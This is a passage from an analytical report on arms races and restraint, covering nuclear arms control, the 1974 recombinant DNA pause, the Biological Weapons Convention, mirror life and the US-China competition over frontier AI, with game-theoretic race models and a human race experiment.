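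| SALT I, 1972 | A freeze on launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites | It expired in 1977 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Two missile-defence sites each, later one | Satellites and radar | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT II, 1979 | 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers each | Satellites and some data | The US Senate never voted on it |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Data exchange and inspection | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
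| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers each | Satellites, data exchange and inspection | It expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads each | Satellites, data exchange and inspection | It expired in February 2026 |

The difficulty of checking compliance shaped these agreements from the start. In 1963 the two sides could detect tests in the air from far away, but underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to settle doubtful cases, and the Soviet Union offered three. They left underground tests out of the treaty and continued to carry them out.

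SALT I limited launchers because satellites could count them. Each country promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its missiles from them. But satellite images couldn't show how many warheads were inside a missile, and both countries were learning to put several warheads on each missile. The number of American long-range warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s, while the number of missiles hardly changed.

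Multiple warheads also made striking first more tempting. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and needs two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo. If each missile has one warhead, an attacker who fires everything destroys only 500 missiles and has none left. If each missile has three, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 with 667 missiles and keep 333. Submarines and bombers would still survive to strike back, which is one reason both countries kept them.

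The ABM Treaty limited missile defences, which can also drive an arms race. If one country can shoot down incoming missiles, its rival will want more missiles so that some get through. By giving up most of its defences, each country accepted that the other could always retaliate.

SALT I did not reduce either arsenal, but *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, credits the SALT agreements with leading to later treaties that did. This seems fair, because the agreements got both countries used to counting each other's weapons. The larger change came in the 1980s, when Mikhail Gorbachev let American inspectors into Soviet missile bases and allowed some to be stationed outside a missile factory. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty.

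Under New START, the United States and Russia told each other twice a year how many missiles, bombers and warheads they had and where they kept them. Inspectors could visit up to ten bases a year that had weapons ready for use, and at each one they could pick a missile and count its warheads. If a country secretly put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, one random check would have a 10 percent chance of finding a missile with extra warheads, ten checks would have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one, and twenty would have an 88 percent chance.

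Treaties account for only part of the fall from 70,300 warheads. In the autumn of 1991, George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspections. The Cold War was ending, and neither expected the other to attack.

Good verification didn't protect the treaties from changes in policy. The United States left the ABM Treaty because it wanted defences against countries such as North Korea. Russia responded by abandoning START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. The INF Treaty broke down over a Russian cruise missile that the United States said had too long a range. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, so they could not settle the dispute.

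### After New START

New START was failing well before it expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid and never resumed. In a November 2022 podcast, *New New START or New Finish?*, Lewis and Stein discussed how hard it would be to restart inspections during the war in Ukraine. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would keep to the treaty's limits.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. For the first time in decades, no agreement limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. In August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом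 хорошего* (2026) that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and that the two countries were not talking.

The United States and Russia could quickly exceed the treaty's limits, because many of their missiles carry fewer warheads than they can hold. In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, said the United States had confirmed that it was ready to load spare warheads and convert some bombers back to nuclear use. He acknowledged that Washington was not yet talking about a direct increase in warheads, as Mamrov (2026) reports in *Гатилов* on a Russian state news site. Each side can still count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, but without inspections it is more likely to misjudge how many warheads the other has loaded.

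In late September the Kremlin said that US-Russia arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but gave no date and announced no arms control talks. China has consistently refused to negotiate three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the US and Russia (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). The leaders also repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, dismisses this as a vow that Reagan and Gorbachev had already made in 1985.

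### Was the race necessary?

Defenders of the nuclear buildup argue that each side had good reason to fear the other and that deterrence kept the peace. In more than forty years as enemies, the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly on a large scale, although they came close over Cuba. Neither could safely have disarmed alone. Critics reply that much of the race was a response to weapons that did not exist, first the German bomb and then hundreds of Soviet missiles.

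Both can be right, because deterrence doesn't require matching the enemy's arsenal. Once a country has enough weapons to retaliate after an attack, more add little to its safety. In 1968 McNamara's Pentagon estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroy 76 percent of Soviet industry. Another 400 would raise these figures only to 39 and 77 percent. The United States needed more than 400 because an attack might destroy many before they could be used, but in 1967 it had about 31,000 nuclear weapons of all kinds.

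By the cutback test, some nuclear arms were probably necessary once both sides had the bomb and neither trusted the other, but most of the race was gratuitous. The world has since got rid of more than 80 percent of its warheads, and the nuclear powers still deter one another. The deepest cuts came only after the Cold War ended. They might have been harder to agree on earlier, but McNamara's figures suggest they would have been nearly as safe.

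The long peace is also weaker evidence for deterrence than it seems. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent each year, the two countries would have had about a two-in-three chance of avoiding one between the first Soviet test in 1949 and the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991. Nobody knows the true risk, but keeping more weapons on high alert made accidents like the one at Goldsboro more likely.

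## Gene splicing, germ weapons and other technologies held back

The nuclear powers agreed to cut their arsenals only after they had built tens of thousands of warheads. People in some other fields held back much sooner, in one case before the technology existed. Restraint can mean giving up a technology or developing it more slowly than possible. It is good evidence about arms races only if somebody had a strong reason to go ahead.

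### The pause in gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a piece of DNA from one species and join it to DNA from another, and they called the result recombinant DNA. They could put it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. They usually used *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some biologists worried that altered bacteria might escape and spread among people. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had put off one such experiment in 1971 after colleagues objected.

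In a July 1974 letter to *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers worldwide to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself. For experiments with other animal DNA, they asked only for caution. They admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay or even end some worthwhile research.

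The signers included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the main technique and so had a lot to lose from a pause. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone observed the pause, which it calls the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end it. Their summary statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), recommended that most of the work resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. The safest experiments required only that researchers wear a laboratory coat and not eat, drink or smoke at the bench. The riskiest needed air locks,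 showers and filtered air. Since people make mistakes, the scientists also wanted to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They agreed to be strict at first and relax the precautions if the risks proved smaller than feared. The statement recommended postponing a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued rules along these lines in June 1976. The rules bound only researchers the NIH funded, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies followed them voluntarily. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied them. Congress considered several bills to make the rules binding on everyone but passed none.

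The NIH relaxed its rules substantially in 1979 and again in the early 1980s, until most routine experiments needed no special approval. The main reason was new evidence. Specialists concluded in 1977 that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. In one test, bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself.

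Gene splicing could also make money. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, during the pause, and licences eventually brought in about $255 million. Genentech, the company Boyer co-founded, announced in 1978 that bacteria had made human insulin, which went on sale a few years later.

James Watson, one of the signers, came to regret the letter. Berg was less sure. According to Distillations, a history of science magazine, he told a television interviewer in 1977 that the letter had been right at the time, but that he didn't know what he would do if he had to decide again. Scientists had overestimated the risks, but they could not have known this in 1974, and finding out more justified a seven-month delay.

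The pause is evidence that rival laboratories can all stop at once. It helped that few people had the skills, many of them knew one another, and nobody expected a long wait. The pause is much weaker evidence that people would give up a profitable technology for decades, because most of the rules were gone by the time the technology made money.

Biologists have had a harder time restraining the editing of human embryos. UN News (2015) reported that a UNESCO bioethics committee opposed changes to the human genome that a person's descendants would inherit. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. His work shows how easily one determined researcher can break a norm if the tools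 are cheap. But it didn't set off a race to produce more such children, probably because most scientists thought the procedure unsafe and parents had other ways to avoid passing on most genetic diseases.

### Germ weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and continue only defensive research. He did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States lost very little by holding back alone, although that is the worst outcome in both standard games. American nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. Germs are also poor weapons for an army, since they take days to work and can drift back over its own troops if the wind changes.

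Nixon's advisers also argued, as the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had for years, that biological weapons could be a cheap means of mass killing for countries that couldn't afford nuclear ones. By developing biological weapons, the United States was showing poorer countries how to threaten it. The strongest country has good reason to keep cheap weapons from spreading, even if it has to give up its own.

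Britain had proposed a treaty in 1968, and countries began to sign the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but allows work with germs for peaceful purposes such as making vaccines. The Soviet Union opposed inspections, and the treaty provides for none. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States accepted these terms because it had already decided to give up the weapons.

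The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, and at the programme's height employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the breach in 1992.

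Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying about having stopped developing germ weapons. If Soviet leaders believed this too, they may have been in a trust dilemma, and inspections in both countries might have reassured them. But they may have wanted the weapons whatever the Americans did, and believing that the Americans were cheating would have been a convenient excuse.

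Inspections for germ weapons would have been much harder than counting missiles from space. A factory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, and a country can destroy a stock of germs quickly and grow another. Negotiators worked on an inspection plan from 1995 to 2001. The United States rejected it, arguing that inspectors would miss determined cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and of its own defensive research.

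The treaty has probably done some good. Most countries have never tried to build biological weapons, and no government now openly claims a right to have them. But the country with the strongest interest in cheating did so for about twenty years and was never punished.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Nobody can make one yet, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), from the research organisation RAND, estimates that scientists might be able to in ten to thirty years.

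In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists urged that nobody try to make mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explains that immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against a mirror bacterium. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it either. It might therefore spread through the wild and cause fatal infections in many species. Built-in safeguards would not be enough, because somebody else could remove them. Most of the group had been sceptical of the danger at first.

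Some of them had hoped to create mirror life. The first author, Kate Adamala, told The New York Times (2024) that the idea was "inherently incredibly cool". According to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a project that aimed to build mirror cells, and Chinese and European agencies paid for related work. The scientists behind the warning don't believe anyone is now trying to create mirror bacteria.

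A German government advisory committee on biological safety has since examined the warning and supported its main findings. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium, and in March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. These bodies can only advise, but funders can refuse to pay for research, and some have done so. Renaissance Philanthropy, an American organisation, announced in November 2025 that it would not fund research towards mirror organisms. Britain's main public funder has done less, adding mirror biology to its list of topics open to misuse, as Ireland reports.

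The strictest decision so far came in July 2026, when the United States Government (2026) issued a policy that bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. The ban is in a footnote to much broader restrictions on experiments that could make germs more dangerous. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broader restrictions would make it harder to deal with outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research*.

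The policy doesn't forbid privately funded research, although officials are to look into ways to cover it. In *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) estimate that a determined effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might produce mirror bacteria sooner than expected. A large company or a billionaire could afford that. As of September 2026, no government had passed a law against such research, according to the Chinese magazine *Science & Technology Review*.

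Cuéllar and colleagues contrast mirror life with nuclear weapons. Diplomats began to discuss controlling atomic energy only after the United States had bombed two cities, and the bomb gave its owners a military advantage. Mirror bacteria don't exist, and they would have few uses. The clearest would be making mirror-image molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs, but chemists can already make these molecules without the bacteria. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Sebastian Oehm, who signed the warning and co-founded a company that works on mirror molecules, describes the bacteria as "not very useful, but very dangerous" and the molecules as the reverse. A ban on the bacteria could therefore still allow work on the molecules.

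It is harder to say where dangerous research begins. Ribosomes assemble a cell's proteins, and a mirror ribosome would be useful for making drugs but also a big step towards a mirror cell. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, would rather nobody made one, but could accept it if researchers never put it into a cell. Oehm wants the line drawn well short of making a mirror bacterium, so that someone who goes slightly over it doesn't cause a disaster.

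Some scientists doubt the danger. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, points out that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should still work on mirror bacteria. Fady's organisation is offering grants to study these questions without using mirror bacteria. If Perrin is right, the world will have lost little by holding back, because the bacteria have so few uses.

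Mirror life is a good example of acting early, before any company or laboratory depends on the technology. But the restraint has not really been tested, because nobody is known to want a mirror bacterium badly enough to race to build one.

### Technologies left unbuilt

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on the law and governance of AI, has collected many other cases. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he argues that history contains a surprising number of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, even though they looked promising and many people at the time thought they were inevitable. His examples include the following:

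- **Nuclear-powered aircraft.** The United States worked on a bomber that could stay in the air for days, and spent about $1 billion before President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961.
- **Weather weapons.** From 1967 to 1972 American planes seeded clouds over Indochina to make rain fall on enemy supply routes. A treaty of 1977 banned hostile uses of weather control.
- **A Soviet internet.** The computer scientist Viktor Glushkov proposed a national network for managing the economy in 1962. Soviet leaders refused to build the full version in 1970, after ministries had fought over who would control it.
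- **Machines that think.** DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a ten-year programme to build intelligent machines in 1983. In the early 1990s it moved the money to more practical computing.
- **Nuclear weapons.** Between 31 and 38 countries started or considered a nuclear weapons programme, and most gave it up. Nine countries have the weapons today.

Maas gives no formal rule for choosing cases. In some, people deliberately avoided a danger, while others are simply delays. He includes the flying shuttle, which sped up weaving but which nobody seems to have thought of until 1733, and French hovertrains, which lost out to rival interests within the French state. Neither is much evidence about whether people can resist a dangerous technology that they want and know how to build.

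He thinks that people notice too few cases of restraint because new weapons and failed treaties are memorable, while histories barely mention weapons that nobody built. Governments also keep some abandoned projects secret. When a cancelled project does become known, people tend to assume that it could never have worked, since otherwise the government would have raced to build it. Anyone who assumes this can never observe restraint, because they will dismiss every example of it as a useless technology.

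This is a good point, but the opposite mistake is just as easy to make. A researcher who looks for technologies that nobody built will find plenty, since most ideas are never carried out. To estimate how often restraint works, one would need a list of dangerous technologies that somebody both wanted and could have built, including those that went ahead. Forty cases of restraint would be impressive on a list of 50, but on a list of 4,000 they would suggest that restraint almost always fails. Nobody has made such a list, so Maas's survey can show that restraint is possible but not how likely it is.

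Maas recognises that the reasons for each decision also matter. He credits treaties with ending the American weather programme, but the rainmaking stopped in 1972, soon after newspapers exposed it, and the treaty came five years later. Describing most of the nuclear programmes as voluntarily cancelled is also generous, since South Korea and Taiwan stopped under heavy American pressure and Iraq lost its programme after a war.

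### Who had a reason to go ahead?

An arms race needs a rival, so the most useful cases are those where a capable rival had a strong reason to go ahead. The judgements in the table are rough, and historians could dispute several of them.

| Case | Capable rival with a strong reason to go ahead? | What holding back cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Yes, other laboratories | Some months of research | All paused, then resumed |
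| American biological weapons, 1969 | Yes, the Soviet Union | Little | The Soviet Union secretly went ahead |
| Editing human embryos | A few researchers | Little so far | One known breach by 2018 |
| Mirror life | None known | Little | Nobody known to be trying |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft, 1961 | Not once missiles worked | Little | Both superpowers gave up |
| Weather weapons, 1972 | Doubtful | Little | A treaty followed |
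| Soviet internet, 1970 | Yes, the United States | A great deal, in hindsight | The United States built one |
| Nuclear weapons in Argentina and Brazil, 1980s | Yes, each other | Possibly a lot | Both stopped |

By this count, a capable rival had a strong reason to go ahead in four of the eight cases, and it did so in two of them. In the third, the laboratories all stopped, but only for seven months. The fourth is Argentina and Brazil, the only pair that both held back for good.

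The nuclear aircraft is a good example of a technology that was easy to give up. In December 1958 an American magazine falsely reported that the Soviets were already flying a nuclear-powered bomber, which led to calls for the United States to catch up, much as the missile gap did. Kennedy could still cancel the aircraft because long-range missiles did the same job faster, for less money and without flying a reactor over people's homes. The Soviets also gave up, for similar reasons. DARPA's programme ended mainly because the machines fell short of its planners' hopes, so it isn't evidence that a government would turn down machines that worked.

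Giving up the Soviet network turned out to be a serious loss, but nobody did it to avoid a danger. The officials who blocked it were protecting their own ministries and probably had little idea what they were losing. Maas's survey includes many cases like this, which suggest that governments often fail to pursue their interests. That is encouraging for anyone who thinks races are inevitable, but these cases don't offer a method that anyone could use on purpose.

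Argentina and Brazil are closer to what a deliberate halt would require. In the 1970s and 1980s both had secret nuclear facilities that could have led to a bomb, and each worried about the other. After both countries returned to civilian rule, their presidents visited each other's secret sites. In 1991 they set up a joint agency whose inspectors still check the nuclear material in both countries. However, they had three advantages that the United States and the Soviet Union lacked when they argued over the Baruch plan: neither country had a bomb yet, they had not fought each other since the 1850s, and their new civilian leaders wanted to rein in their own armed forces.

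Sweden also dropped its plans for a nuclear bomb in the 1960s, although it had the skills to build one and faced a nuclear-armed Soviet Union across the Baltic. The Swedish armed forces needed the money for ordinary weapons, and Swedish leaders had reason to expect American help in a war. Even a country with a real enemy can therefore hold back if it has another way to stay safe, but the superpowers had no stronger ally to rely on.

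### Is AI too profitable?

One objection to using these cases as a guide to AI is that AI is far more profitable. Nobody was making money from nuclear bombers or mirror bacteria. Maas accepts much of this. He notes that unilateral restraint has been easier when a technology would take a long time to build and earn nothing along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He thinks these conditions are weaker or absent for AI. An AI company can sell each new model while it works on the next, so it doesn't have to wait for a distant and uncertain return.

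One reply is that governments do hold back profitable products. A drug company may have to spend years on trials before it can sell a new medicine, however much money it loses by waiting. Companies accept this partly because the same rule applies to their competitors. A company is unlikely to stop on its own when it could profit by continuing, but a law can stop all of them together. The reply is weaker for competition between countries, because no regulator has authority over them.

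Another reply is that a limit on AI could leave most of the profit intact. Governments could restrict only the development of more capable models and let companies keep selling the ones they have, much as the mirror-life scientists want to ban mirror bacteria but allow mirror molecules. But useful and dangerous abilities are harder to separate in AI. A model that is better at finding flaws in software can help people repair programs or attack them. More capable models are also usually worth more money.

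Katja Grace, who makes a broader case for slowing AI, also questions whether anyone has a real incentive to build a technology that is likely to kill them. If AI were as dangerous as some researchers fear, the expected profit would be much smaller than it looks, even for the winner. But a company's leaders have to believe in the danger before it can change their plans. Berg and the mirror-life scientists believed in the dangers of their own fields, and most of their colleagues came to agree or at least go along. They also had much less money at stake than AI companies do.

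## The race to build advanced AI and what its winner would get

Companies in the United States and China are competing to build frontier AI, the most capable AI models at a given time, and their governments are competing for the power it may bring. The same companies do most of the work in both races. They mainly want customers and investors, while each government may fear that the other will use AI to dominate it.

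### Who is ahead

In late 2026 the strongest public models come from three American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their models have stayed close in ability. At the end of 2025, on an index of general ability from the research organisation Epoch AI, Google's best model scored 154, OpenAI's 152 and Anthropic's 150, with overlapping margins of error. The best Chinese models scored about 145. On the same index, every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American.

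The company with the best model can charge the most for it, but only until a rival releases a better one. Investors also pay for progress long before it earns a profit. The Chinese developer Z.ai made only $105 million in revenue in 2025, yet its market value rose from $7 billion in January 2026 to $65 billion in July, according to CAISI (2026), a US government centre that tests AI models. Cheap competitors also put pressure on the leading companies. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked above models from Anthropic and OpenAI for one kind of programming and cost much less. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) questions how long American companies can keep charging premium prices.

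Estimates of China's lag depend on the method. Epoch AI and CAISI's (2026) evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro both measure it in months. The British government's AI Security Institute does the same for hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Bloomberg Intelligence, a market research firm, compares test scores instead. Its figures appear in ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) and, more recently, in the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

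| Period | Comparison | China's lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–25 | Best models overall | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro against the frontier | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Mid-2026 | Two Chinese models on hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
| June 2026 | Best models overall | 6 percent | ChinaTechNews |
| Autumn 2026 | Best models overall | About 3 percent | China Daily |

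A gap that looks small in percentages can take months to close. In March 2026 the best Chinese model was 2.7 percent behind on Stanford University's index, and a month later CAISI estimated that DeepSeek was eight months behind. Results also vary by task. Kimi K3 did well at programming, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse than the best models at hacking.

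Observers disagree about whether China is catching up. Bloomberg Intelligence found the gap shrinking through most of 2026. According to The Decoder, a technology news site that suspects CAISI of having a political agenda, CAISI found the gap widening, while independent measurements showed it roughly constant. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that the gap could reach nine months, citing American export controls on chips, China's still-maturing chip industry and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A lead of four to nine months fits most of this evidence, which covers only models that outsiders can test. Companies often have stronger models that they have not released.

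Private investors also put far more into American AI ($285.9 billion) than into Chinese AI ($12.4 billion), according to Stanford figures in The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). These figures leave out government money, which matters more in China.

### What China is racing for

China's official policy prioritizes wide use of AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan, issued in August 2025, aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. China installs about nine times as many industrial robots as the United States. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that the country was finding its own path in efficient models, open-source development and industrial uses.

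Other evidence suggests a larger ambition. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AI of broadly human ability or just general-purpose AI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that superintelligence was the company's ultimate goal. Chinese companies cannot pursue such goals on this scale for long if the government objects.

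The evidence suggests but does not prove that the government's main aim is wide use of AI. A country short of advanced chips would have to stress efficiency and practical uses whatever it wanted in the long run. A government secretly racing for superintelligence would also have little reason to announce it. The two policies look much alike from outside, since both require chips, data centres and skilled researchers.

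If China is not racing for superintelligence, an American sprint could lead it to start, which is one of the main arguments of *Against racing to AGI*. Americans still feared a German atomic bomb after the German programme had ended, but their fear did not lead Germany to restart it, because Germany never learned how far ahead they were, whereas China can read about American AI companies in the news.

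### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show how such a race affects safety. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to µ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins and builds the first powerful AI. Whether this AI is safe depends only on the winner's *s*. It works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

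A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Teams don't care who wins when *e* is 0, and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. This is less strange than it sounds, because a team may know its budget without knowing how hard the problem is. The teams all choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε (epsilon), two things happen:

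- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to the team, and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*. The expected gain is therefore ε*se*/µ.
- In the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

Teams cut safety until the gain equals the loss, which gives

*s* = µ/(*en*)

or complete safety if this is more than 1. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster when µ is 1.

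| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Full enmity (*e* = 1) | 50% | 80% |
| Half enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 60% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because each has less chance of winning anyway, and so less to lose by taking risks. Less enmity between teams makes the race safer, as does a higher µ, which means that winning depends more on skill and less on skipping precautions.

This race is gratuitous by the cutback test. With two teams and full enmity, each team has a half chance of winning, and half of all wins end in disaster, so each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both chose complete safety, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would be 0.5. But if one team chose complete safety, its rival would do best by lowering its own safety to about 0.82, because it would then win two times in three and have an expected payoff of 0.54. The teams are in something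 like a prisoner's dilemma, even though a disaster is as bad for the winner as for everyone else.

Surprisingly, information can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if the teams know nothing about capabilities. It rises to 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it. If each also knows the other's, the chance is 42 percent. The stronger team always wins in that case, but it has to cut its safety level to *D*/*e*, where *D* is its lead and *e* is the level of enmity. With a lead of 0.1 and full enmity, its safety level is only 0.1. AI companies publish test results that show how close their public models are, so the real race looks more like this case than the one where teams know nothing.

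The model leaves out a lot by assuming that teams choose their safety level only once and cannot negotiate, and that the first powerful AI decides the whole outcome. Real companies release a new AI system every few months and can change course when a rival does.

### Newer models and experiments

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can adjust their speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable company gets ahead of what that research can handle, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Neither company cares about the harm to anyone else.

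Self-interest can still make the companies slow down. Suppose that their profits grow by 20 percent a year if both race and by 10 percent if both advance only as fast as safety research. If racing also brings a constant risk of disaster of about 10 percent a year, the extra growth only just makes up for it. Above that level of risk, both would rather slow down together, but that doesn't guarantee that they will. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, and restraint is the only one when it is high. In between, either is stable, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do.

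The companies in the example would still accept a 9 percent risk of disaster each year, which would be appalling if the disaster killed large numbers of people. A company that also counted those deaths would slow down much sooner.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder to maintain, the reverse of the 2013 result about information. In their model, a company can respond when it sees its rival speed up. A rival that can hide its progress for a while can build a bigger lead before anyone responds, so it gains more by cheating. Their result is probably the better guide to how an agreement would work, since companies can watch one another over time, while the 2013 result is more useful for predicting what happens without one.

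Similarly, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more companies shifts its resources towards speed.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised a player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds and then ended at random.

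Players were about as likely to choose unsafe development when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent. Their general attitude to risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices either. The other player mattered more. The odds of an unsafe choice were roughly 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one, and players who fell behind tended to take more risks than those ahead.

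The researchers had planned to test the effects of risk levels and risk attitudes. They found the rival's influence only when they explored the data afterwards, so that finding needs a new test. The game also put only the player who took the risk in danger. Still, people who raise their risks because a rival has done so behave much like the teams in *Racing to the Precipice*. AI language models given the same game chose more extreme strategies than people did, according to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026).

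### The case for racing

Supporters of racing believe that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Katzke and Futerman quote him along with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI of broadly human ability. (Amodei has since called for AI companies to slow down together.)

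If superintelligence would let one country dominate the rest, it matters a great deal which country gets it. China is a one-party state that censors its critics and already uses AI to watch its people. Even Katzke and Futerman, who oppose a race, would prefer a world led by a democratic United States to one led by China or Russia. By the cutback test, the race is therefore necessary if an agreement would leave the United States exposed to a secret Chinese project.

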